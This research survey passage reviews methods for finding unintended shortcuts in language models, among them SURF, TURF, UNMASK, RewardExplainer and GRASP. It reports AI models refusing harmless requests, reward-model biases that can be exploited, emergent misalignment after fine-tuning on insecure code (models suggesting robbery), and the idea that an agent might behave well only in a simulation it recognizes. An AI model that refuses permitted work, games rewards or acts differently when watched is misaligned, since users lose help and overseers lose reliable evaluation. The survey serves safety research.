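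Proxies that concern the overseer are harder to test. "Do the task" and "get the grader's approval" differ only where the grader is mistaken, so whoever judges those cases must judge better than the grader did. Other proxies might differ from the goal only when the system has far more freedom to act than anyone has yet given it. Engineers could describe such a situation to a reward model or build a simulation of it, but a capable agent might recognize the simulation and behave as intended there. A reward model could still help, because its scores show which goals the training data leave open, and researchers can get those scores without observing the agent. Nobody has tested this on a goal the researchers did not already know about.

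## Searching language models for shortcuts nobody named

Liu and colleagues could list a Waterbirds model's errors because every picture had one correct label. A language model that replies in free text can give many good answers to the same request, so engineers searching it for shortcuts need some way to identify failures other than comparing its answers with recorded ones.

An engineer can describe a bad behaviour in writing, for instance "the assistant contradicts a user who is right", without knowing which requests cause it. A program can then search for the trigger, which is the feature of a request that causes the behaviour. The trigger corresponds to the background in Waterbirds.

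*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an early search of this kind. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the harmful replies. The researchers collected tens of thousands of failures this way, including offensive replies and leaked training data, but they do not claim the method finds every critical oversight. It could find only failures the classifier recognized as harmful.

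### Searching with a written rubric

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) designed a search for shortcuts that language models learn during post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from many separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the data rarely show where a behaviour should stop. If a set of coding exercises happens to use formal vocabulary, for example, the model may learn to treat formal vocabulary as a request for code.

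Their tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), needs only the model's answers. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a rubric, which describes one kind of bad behaviour and says when the same behaviour would be appropriate.
2. The program draws up to five attributes from a long list. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model had extracted the list from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model.
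3. Another language model writes a prompt that fits all the attributes drawn. Each round normally produces 360 prompts.
4. The model under test answers each prompt, and a judge, which is also a language model, scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. Scores above 70 indicate unambiguous failures.
5. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and uses them to decide which attributes to draw more often in the next round.

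The weight of an attribute $a$ in the next round is

$$w(a)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}s_j\cdot\mathbf 1[a\in A_j]$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the collection of kept prompts, $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$, and $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind it. Suppose the program has kept three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 30. If "asks the assistant to confirm a fact" was behind the first two and "is in Russian" was behind the third, their weights are 170 and 30, and the program will draw the request for confirmation nearly six times as often. A search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each tends to settle on a different kind of failure.

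They used SURF on six commercial models and Tülu 3, with a separate rubric for each of five behaviours. Each search selected 75 answers, and the table gives the percentage of these that violated the rubric.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
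| Contradicts the user wrongly | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Ignores needs such as distress | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Needless mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the 75 answers are the worst found among the 27,000 to 81,000 prompts that the parallel searches generate at the usual settings. A model could score 100% while failing on as few as one in a thousand of those prompts, which the program had already steered towards failure. A low percentage could mean that the model is robust or that the search worked badly, and Murray and colleagues mention both possibilities for mathematics.

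The judge may also have affected the comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge for the rubric on contradicting the user, and it had the lowest score of any model on that behaviour. It may really be better at this, but a judge could also overlook mistakes it would make itself.

To check that the failures were not flukes, the researchers took the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 variations of each that kept its substance, and sampled 100 answers to every variation. Outside mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original prompts. The failures are therefore repeatable, but the test did not measure how often users write such prompts. When the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describe the intended behaviour at length, failure rates fell greatly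 but not to zero.

One failure was especially easy to repeat. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected most small sums like this, except those in which the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Murray and colleagues then tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. The model always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never did to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Although they had collected many examples of the behaviour, they could not see a clear pattern in the wordings that triggered it.

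### Tracing a failure to the training data

For Tülu 3, whose developers at the research institute Ai2 published its training data, the researchers could look for the trigger directly. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), first has a language model describe every training prompt with ten attributes and every training answer with ten more. The program then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. Given an answer that violated a rubric, it goes through four steps:

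1. One judge lists ten features of the answer without seeing the rubric. Another judge, who has the rubric, picks the three most responsible for the failure. Keeping the rubric from the first judge prevents empty descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
2. For each of the three features, the program finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that led to those answers and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs.
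4. It reports as the trigger whichever feature of the failed prompt belongs to the cluster with the highest count.

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used formal language. TURF traced this to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one set of coding exercises.

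The counts show which features go together but do not correct for how common each feature is. A feature found in a large share of the training prompts could therefore rank highest for many unrelated behaviours. Liu and colleagues' enrichment figures for JTT's error set did correct for this.

Murray and colleagues tested whether the training data caused one failure by changing the data and retraining. Tülu 3's data include about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to reject false premises. About 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained models on varying numbers of these false-premise questions and of true-premise questions that the assistant answered normally. Removing false-premise questions or adding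 true-premise ones made the models reject fewer true premises, and they still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Removing all 11,000 prompts also made the model less inclined to contradict people in general.

JTT would have found nothing in those 250 questions, because every recorded answer rejects the premise. A model that rejects any question of that form gets all of them right, so it makes no errors from which JTT could infer a group. The questions with true premises that the researchers added are the missing minority group. SURF did not need that group in the training data, because it wrote new questions and used a judge with knowledge of the facts.

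Later training did not reliably remove the shortcuts. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics sets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of the answers use a Python library called sympy, which the model cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions, the use of sympy rose by 50% and accuracy fell, because the model often made up incorrect output for the library. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers. Later training strengthened some other shortcuts and weakened others, and the researchers could not predict which. TURF looks only at the example answers from the earlier stage. Both tools cover only single replies, so neither has been tried on a multi-step agent.

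### Writing suspected shortcuts as programs

Text classification datasets come with correct labels, so a search for shortcuts does not need a rubric. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use these labels to find shortcuts and give each one a readable name. They tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small language models that they trained on datasets including MultiNLI and CivilComments.

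1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains "never", "no" or "not".
2. A second language model checks the programs, GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones, and the method merges those that pick out nearly the same texts.
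3. Each program runs on 5,000 labelled examples. A pattern survives if it goes with one label significantly more often than chance in two separate parts of the data.
4. Among texts that contain the pattern but have a different label, the method checks whether the classifier still chooses the associated label unusually often. These texts are the pattern's minority group.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and the second model confirms that the correct label has not changed.

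The last step compares the classifier's probability for the associated label $y_k$ before and after the edit:

$$\Delta p=p_\theta(y_k\mid x^{\text{edited}})-p_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

If the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern. The edits are a stronger test than finding that the pattern correlates with a label, since the classifier may ignore the pattern.

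On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the method narrowed them to ten. These included the negation words that Liu and colleagues had treated as the shortcut, and overlap between the two sentences, which makes a classifier predict too often that the second follows from the first. The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. A full run cost less than $10 in language model fees.

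The pattern that failed for both classifiers, words like "always" in one sentence paired with words like "never" in the other, had the strongest link to a label. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some confirmed patterns. The researchers estimate that a test with only 27 edited pairs would detect the effect about a third of the time, so the classifiers may well use this pattern too.

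On film reviews, the method found that words such as "excellent" went with positive labels, but none of the 13 patterns it could test on two datasets passed the editing step. The researchers expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier should detect, and a review that praises a film in other words is still positive. The CivilComments results were harder to interpret. When the method removed overlapping patterns together, the edits confirmed all ten. Six of them contain words for religious, racial or sexual identity, which are clearly shortcuts for toxicity. The largest effect, however, came from derogatory terms such as "idiot". Insults are much of what makes a comment toxic, so a person would still have to decide whether to count this pattern as a shortcut, since Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that data and labels alone cannot settle the question.

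Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns as group labels and retrained the last layer of BERT on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used human labels for the same purpose. The patterns covered six of the eight identities in those labels, all but "male" and "female". For MultiNLI, they used a test set designed so that the overlap shortcut fails. The best correction raised BERT's accuracy on it by 12.6 points, to 65.0%.

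They left JTT out of their CivilComments results because BERT's error rate was only about 3%, too low for upweighting to work. Liu and colleagues' reference model had misclassified about 11% of the comments in this dataset. An error set is informative only if the model still makes enough mistakes, whereas UNMASK can test a well-trained classifier for a pattern even if it makes few.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three steps on RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. Several patterns match biases that other researchers had already reported in reward models. Length and formatting were associated with rejection in one part of the collection, and headings were linked to preference judgements in another. In the safety section, a pattern for apologetic refusals picked out only answers with the same label. In one part, none of the 95 proposals survived.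 The instructions to GPT-4o gave text length and punctuation as examples of what to look for, although Ravuru and Srivastava describe the biases as recovered without prompting. The experiment included no reward model, so the results link patterns to preferences in the data but do not show that any reward model relies on those patterns.

UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can detect. A one-line test can count words or headings, but it can't detect that an answer flatters its reader or avoids a difficult question. The researchers acknowledge that UNMASK can't find shortcuts in topic, style or meaning.

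### Explaining a reward model's preferences

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, describe shortcuts in ordinary sentences, which can express more than a short program can. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two answers to the same prompt and state which features might have led a reward model to score one higher. They test each statement by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. They then train the explainer to favor statements that pass both tests.

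One example tested the statement that the reward model favours answers that clarify the source of their information. Adding "According to the statement" to a short answer raised its score from −1.82 to −0.62, and removing the phrase from a longer answer lowered its score from 2.27 to 0.86. The edit to the short answer also corrected its grammar by changing "FM system" to "FM systems", so the added phrase may not account for all of the gain.

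Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainer's statements passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. Any score change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small, so about a quarter of the statements would pass both tests if the edits moved scores up or down at random. Passing both is therefore fairly weak evidence for any single statement.

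To look for biases, the researchers took 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a statement only if it passed both tests and the reward model disagreed with the human preference for that pair. GPT-5.5 then combined and filtered the remaining statements into six potential biases. The table illustrates them with changes to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" that add little or nothing of substance. The last column shows whether the instructions for generating explanations had already suggested the bias.

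| Bias | Change to the answer | Already suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in other words | Yes, as length and redundancy |
| Prestigious style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" | Yes |
| Mirroring the user | Restates the earlier figure of 68% from the question | Partly, as validation |
| Broadening the scope | Brings up related measures the user did not ask about | No |
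| Assertiveness | "You should expect around 70% accuracy" | Yes, as confidence |
| Numerical uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" | No |

He and colleagues say that the explainer needs no predefined categories of bias. Its output format has none, but about half of the biases it found were listed as examples in its instructions, and part of its training data came from collections of known reward hacks. Two of the biases, broadening the scope and numerical uncertainty, are better evidence that it can find biases its instructions don't suggest. The six biases also differ in kind. Padding resembles the length bias that Fein and colleagues found tractable, while mirroring is closer to the sycophancy they had trouble correcting.

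The filter on human preferences works like JTT's error set. The answer people preferred in each pair is the outcome label, and the reward model makes an error when it disagrees. The explainer adds names for what the errors have in common, and the edits test whether the reward model responds to those features. The sample was small, though. If RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with people on a quarter of the 50 pairs, all six biases came from about a dozen cases.

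The researchers next inserted each bias into rejected answers and retrained the reward model to keep rejecting them. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases. For the strongest of the three reward models, targeted training was only 0.4 points better than training on ordinary data.

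### Naming the behaviour and naming its trigger

These methods replace different parts of what a person would otherwise have to know. The table compares them with JTT.

| Method | What people supply | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | A correct label for every training example | Training examples that the model gets wrong |
| SURF | A rubric for one kind of bad behaviour | New prompts that produce the behaviour |
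| TURF | A failed answer, the rubric and the training data | A likely trigger and the data that taught it |
| UNMASK | A correct label for every text | Named patterns that the classifier uses |
| RewardExplainer | People's preferences between pairs of answers | Named features that the reward model favours |

SURF can find an unanticipated trigger, but somebody must first describe the behaviour. For the rubric on contradicting the user, the researchers also wrote down a suspected cause, too much training against hallucinations and conspiracy theories. Nobody would have written that rubric without such a suspicion. There would be no rubric for a proxy goal whose effects nobody had thought of.

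An engineer could try a much broader rubric, such as "the answer is not what a sensible user would have wanted", but nobody has published a test of SURF with one. The program selects for attributes that produce high scores, so a broad search would probably fill up with the most common failure, perhaps needless refusals, unless some of the parallel runs happened to find other failures. The judge would also have to recognize the unfamiliar behaviour as bad. The researchers' existing rubric has the judge give low scores to absurd prompts or very obscure subjects. This keeps the results realistic, but it would also lower the scores of a proxy goal that diverges from the intended one only in strange situations.

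Some proxies produce no fault that a judge could find in any single answer, such as the preference for particular models' writing styles that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. A rubric that covered only the final answer would also miss the needless web searches in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but a rubric for tool use would catch them.

JTT does not require anyone to describe the failure, so its error set can include kinds of mistakes nobody imagined, but a person still has to work out what the errors have in common. For free text, RewardExplainer comes closest to keeping JTT's advantage while also naming the shortcut, because a person can prefer one answer to another without explaining why.

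Engineers could extend this idea by asking people to compare an assistant's answers, collecting the cases in which the training reward favoured the less popular answer, and having an explainer propose and test reasons for the disagreement. This would not require a rubric, and it might reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of. But if people enjoy flattery, they and the reward will both favour the flattering answer, so the pair will not be collected. To find such a proxy, researchers would need evidence that does not depend on anyone objecting to the answers, such as the changes that training made to the model's weights.

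## Finding an unnamed bias in a model's weight changes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that in the 2025 study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a fixed set of 48 were malicious.

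Nobody had predicted this effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. Fine-tuning on other narrow datasets has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and counterfeiting.

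According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code framed as teaching material, so the insecure code alone does not explain the effect. Plausibly, the model learned to write like someone who hides flaws on purpose, and this persona carried over to other subjects. The persona resembles an agent's proxy goal, because it led to the same answers as the intended lesson throughout training.

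An error set would not have revealed the persona, because the persona never led to an answer that was marked wrong in training. Screening the data for harmful content might not have prevented the problem either. In *Position*, fine-tuning on a dataset of aesthetic preferences that contained no malicious content made 5.88% of the model's coherent answers misaligned.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for such biases in the weights. Their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), trains twice, as JTT does, but uses the first model to find directions in the weights instead of a list of misclassified examples.

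### Blocking a direction in the weights

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights. Fine-tuning adds a change $\Delta W$ to that matrix. Any such change is a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\cdots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\cdots\ge 0$$

The lists $u_1$ and $v_1$ are singular vectors, and $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the first part. When the layer's input points in the direction $v_1$, the change shifts the output in the direction $u_1$ by $\sigma_1$ times the length of the input. Since $\sigma_1$ is the largest strength, the first pair describes the change's strongest effect. If a change had only two parts, with strengths of 3 and 1, the first would account for nine tenths of its total squared size.

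Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, a common technique that keeps the original weights and learns a small correction at each of many sites in the model. GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. At each site, find the strongest pair of singular vectors, $u$ and $v$, in the weight change. Save these and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Start again from the pretrained model and fine-tune on the same data. At every step, remove the part of the gradient that would change the weights along the saved direction.

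The gradient $g$ is the adjustment that training calls for at a site, and the third stage replaces it with

$$g-(u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top$$

This is meant to keep the quantity $u^\top Wv$ at its pretrained value. The model can still use what it had already learned along that direction, but fine-tuning can't make it rely on that direction more. Earlier methods erased the unwanted concept from the model's internal activations, which could also remove something the task needs.

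Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales gradients before applying them, so the weights can still move somewhat along the blocked direction. In one of their experiments, the share of the weight change along that direction averaged 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP.

### When the strongest direction is the bias

The theory behind GRASP divides each example's gradient into a part that teaches the bias and a part that teaches the task:

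$$g_i=\alpha_i\,u_Sv_S^\top+\mu_T+\xi_i$$

Here $u_Sv_S^\top$ is the bias direction and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly example $i$ pushes along it. $\mu_T$ is the average task signal, and $\xi_i$ is how far the task part of this example departs from that average. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The bias is coherent. Every example pushes the weights in the same bias direction, and only the size of the push varies.
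- The task is complex. Its average signal is spread about evenly over $r_T$ separate modes, each with its own input and output directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords written into programs.
- The bias is surprising to the pretrained model, so its average push $\bar\alpha_S$ is much larger than the task signal $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F$. A model that can already write code needs only moderate changes to learn the task, but it has no reason to expect every programmer to be hiding flaws.

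Theorem 1 then says how closely the strongest direction in the weight change matches the bias. Let $q=\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F/\bar\alpha_S$ be the strength of the task signal divided by the strength of the bias, and let $m$ be the match between the two directions. Then

$$m=|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S|,\qquad m\ge 1-\frac{2q}{\sqrt{r_T}}-\text{noise}$$

The match is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when either the input or the output directions are at right angles. The noise grows with how much the examples vary and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

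The proof compares the strength of the weight change along the bias direction with its strength along the strongest direction. A task spread over $r_T$ equal modes can contribute at most $N\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F/\sqrt{r_T}$ along any one direction. Ignoring noise, the strength along the bias direction is therefore at least $N\bar\alpha_S$ minus that amount, and the strongest direction must be at least as strong. If the strongest direction has a match of $m$ with the bias, its strength is at most $mN\bar\alpha_S$ plus the same amount. Combining these two limits gives the bound on $m$.

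The table works out the bound without the noise term. The first column is $q$.

| Task-to-bias ratio | Task modes | Guaranteed match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

When the guarantee is zero, GRASP may still have picked the right direction, but the theorem can't rule out a wrong one. More data would not help in that case, because the number of examples affects only the noise term.

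A second theorem shows that blocking one direction removes at most about $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the average task signal, where $r_T$ is the number of modes in the task. This limit is a quarter for a task with 16 modes, but a task with only one mode could lose all of its signal.

The theory treats the weight change as a sum of gradients that all have the same form. But in real training, gradients change as the model learns, so the experiments matter more than the bound.

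### Three experiments

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, and the 6,000 insecure-code examples. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model eight general questions, 100 times each, and measured how often it still wrote vulnerable code on 1,000 new coding tasks. Vulnerable code counted as success because the fine-tuning was meant to teach it.

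They compared GRASP with two versions of concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes labelled concepts from the model's activations during training. They also compared it with v-ref, which blocks gradients as GRASP does but finds its direction from answers that a judge has labelled aligned or misaligned. The table gives two misalignment rates, one that leaves out incoherent answers and one that includes them.

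| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, first version | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, second version | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| v-ref, 1 pass through the data | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| v-ref, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

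The 4.0% is the better measure of the original problem, since most of the 59.1% is probably nonsense or stray code that the judge scored as badly aligned. Even so, GRASP did better than methods that had labels for the bias. With more training, the misalignment returned under v-ref but not under GRASP. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on 7,049 conversations in which the assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice. A judge also scored from 0 to 5 how well the model followed the instructions used to generate the training data. Two of the comparison methods erased GRASP's directions from the model's activations, one during training and the other afterwards.

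| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Adherence on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Erasing the direction during training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Erasing the direction after training | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

Erasing the direction after training gave the lowest misalignment, but the model then refused 65 of the 800 general questions and engaged with only a third of the medical ones. GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without lowering adherence, though the counts are small, roughly 20 misaligned answers before and 4 after. Erasing the direction during training gave better adherence than GRASP but more misalignment (1.3% versus 0.5%), so GRASP's advantage depends on how much one values that difference.

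For the third experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took human-written posts from finance forums on Reddit and had GPT-4o classify their political lean. They trained the same small model on 2,385 right-leaning and 1,022 neutral posts. To test for drift, they collected 600 of the model's answers on subjects such as immigration and gun control, scoring left-leaning answers 0, neutral or mixed ones 0.5 and right-leaning ones 1. A judge also scored the financial substance of the model's answers from 0 to 5.

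| Method | Average political score | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Erasing the direction during training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Erasing the direction after training | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the drift from 0.137 to 0.061. Erasing the direction after training left only 0.019 more drift than GRASP, a difference that could well be chance with 600 answers. Fine-tuning made the model worse at financial advice, and GRASP recovered about a quarter of the loss. The improvement in financial answers that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues stress is therefore only relative to other fine-tuned models.

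The blocked direction in this experiment may also represent more than politics. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement came from the model relying less on the forums' casual style, which neutral posts probably share with right-leaning ones. Blocking the style could also have reduced the political drift if the two were linked in the model.

None of the three experiments included a run that blocked a random direction, so part of the effect could come from restricting what the model learns. This is less of a concern for the insecure code experiment, where the model learned the task almost fully.

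### Is there one bias direction?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use the weight changes to support the first assumption. In the medical experiment, the strongest direction accounted for 60.2% of the variance and was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next. In the political experiment, it accounted for 63.4% and was on average 2.8 times as strong. Their theory also covers biases with several directions, which GRASP would identify by looking for the largest drop in strength from one direction to the next. The theorem doesn't apply if there is no clear drop.

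They also cite earlier evidence that a single direction in the activations controls emergent misalignment across many fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues found that this holds only for similar training data. In one model, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Erasing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. These results don't contradict GRASP, which finds new directions for each dataset and so needs coherence only within one. But they mean that an engineer can't find a bias once and reuse its direction elsewhere. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has stable internal signatures at all.

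Nadaf's experiments are harder to reconcile with GRASP. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Comparing the activations gave a small set of directions, which he called the "persona subspace". Erasing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking them in the weight gradient, which is closer to what GRASP does, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

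One possible reason is that the directions came from activations, while GRASP takes its directions from the weight change. Nadaf also tried directions from the weight changes of several models that were already misaligned. Preventing a new model from changing its weights along these directions lowered the rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. This was not a replication of GRASP, because the directions were common to several models, while GRASP looks for the strongest direction at every site for one dataset. But blocking weight changes doesn't reliably work, and GRASP's results come only from the team that developed it.

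A low rate of misalignment on general questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding it was substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report no test of this kind, so the 0.0% rate might not hold for questions that resemble the training data.

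### Intended traits can look the same

GRASP requires the bias to have a simpler form than the task, with the bias as one strong direction in the weight changes and the task as many weaker ones. It works without a label for the bias or examples on which the bias leads to a wrong answer. JTT depends on a different kind of simplicity, but GRASP has a similar problem, because a trait that the designers wanted can be just as simple as the bias.

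Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations about billing, deliveries and returns, and every answer has the same polite tone. The tone is coherent and the task is varied, so the first two assumptions hold for politeness as well as they do for malice. The third assumption offers some protection, because chat models are already polite, so the tone would be unsurprising and produce only small gradients. But if the company started from a model without chat training, or wanted an unusual house style, the trait would be both surprising and intended, and GRASP could block it.

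The third assumption can also fail in the other direction. A model trained on a lot of human conversation may already assign high probability to answers that flatter the person asking. Fine-tuning could then make its answers more flattering without that change being the strongest direction in the weights.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that the theorem guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail. GRASP still blocks the strongest direction in the weight change, because every weight change has one. They therefore suggest inspecting the directions and making a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them. We can tell from the weights that the examples have something in common, but not whether anyone wanted the model to learn it. Similarly, Lin and colleagues prove that data alone can't identify the intended feature.

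In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took more than 1,000 of the strongest directions from the weight changes of each of three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 7B. They ran a million conversations through each model, then had a language model summarize, in a few words, the conversations that matched each direction most and least.

Many of the summaries described things that the developers had surely intended, such as refusals (5.5% of Llama's summaries) and mathematics (5.3%). Others described habits that Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented, such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji. In their test of 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

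The emoji result is good evidence that weight changes can reveal a habit nobody was looking for. But the summaries mentioned emoji for only 26 of Qwen's directions. Zhong and Raghunathan picked out such habits from among the skills by reading some of the summaries, having a second language model flag interesting ones and then searching for keywords. The approach also can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations, because it won't appear in a summary.

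GRASP could also be used to interpret a direction, although its developers did not try this. An engineer would keep the model from the first stage, ask it and the final model the same questions, and read the answers that differ most. The differences would show what the blocked direction does, whether it produces a polite tone or a malicious persona. The engineer could then decide which model to use.

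The choice of questions would matter, since ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code made only 4.0% of coherent answers misaligned. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' answers were more malicious when the question lay closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was calculated from averages for groups of up to 20 questions, so single answers are less predictable, but the distance would help an engineer decide which questions to ask first.

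### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into a large number of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Their search had four steps:

1. Give the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and measure how much each feature's activity changes.
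2. Rank the features by their increase. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers kept 1,000.
3. Strengthen each of these artificially in the original model to see whether it causes misaligned answers, and weaken the most effective ones in the fine-tuned model to see whether misalignment falls.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

This left ten features. The most influential, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Being able to strengthen and weaken the features gives stronger evidence of a cause than a change in activity alone, and the texts they respond to make them much easier to interpret than a direction in the weights.

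The first step used questions already known to provoke misaligned answers, so Wang and colleagues repeated it with only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the 100 features that had increased most. Someone who read those 100 without knowing about emergent misalignment might well have become suspicious. But Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well an unsupervised method would do at the third step, separating features that cause the problem from those that accompany it.

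The features can also give an early warning. When as little as 5% of the training data was malicious code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature became more active while the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and scored zero on the same misalignment test. This is encouraging for finding unanticipated proxies, because the feature responded to a different kind of misbehaviour from the one that led researchers to it.

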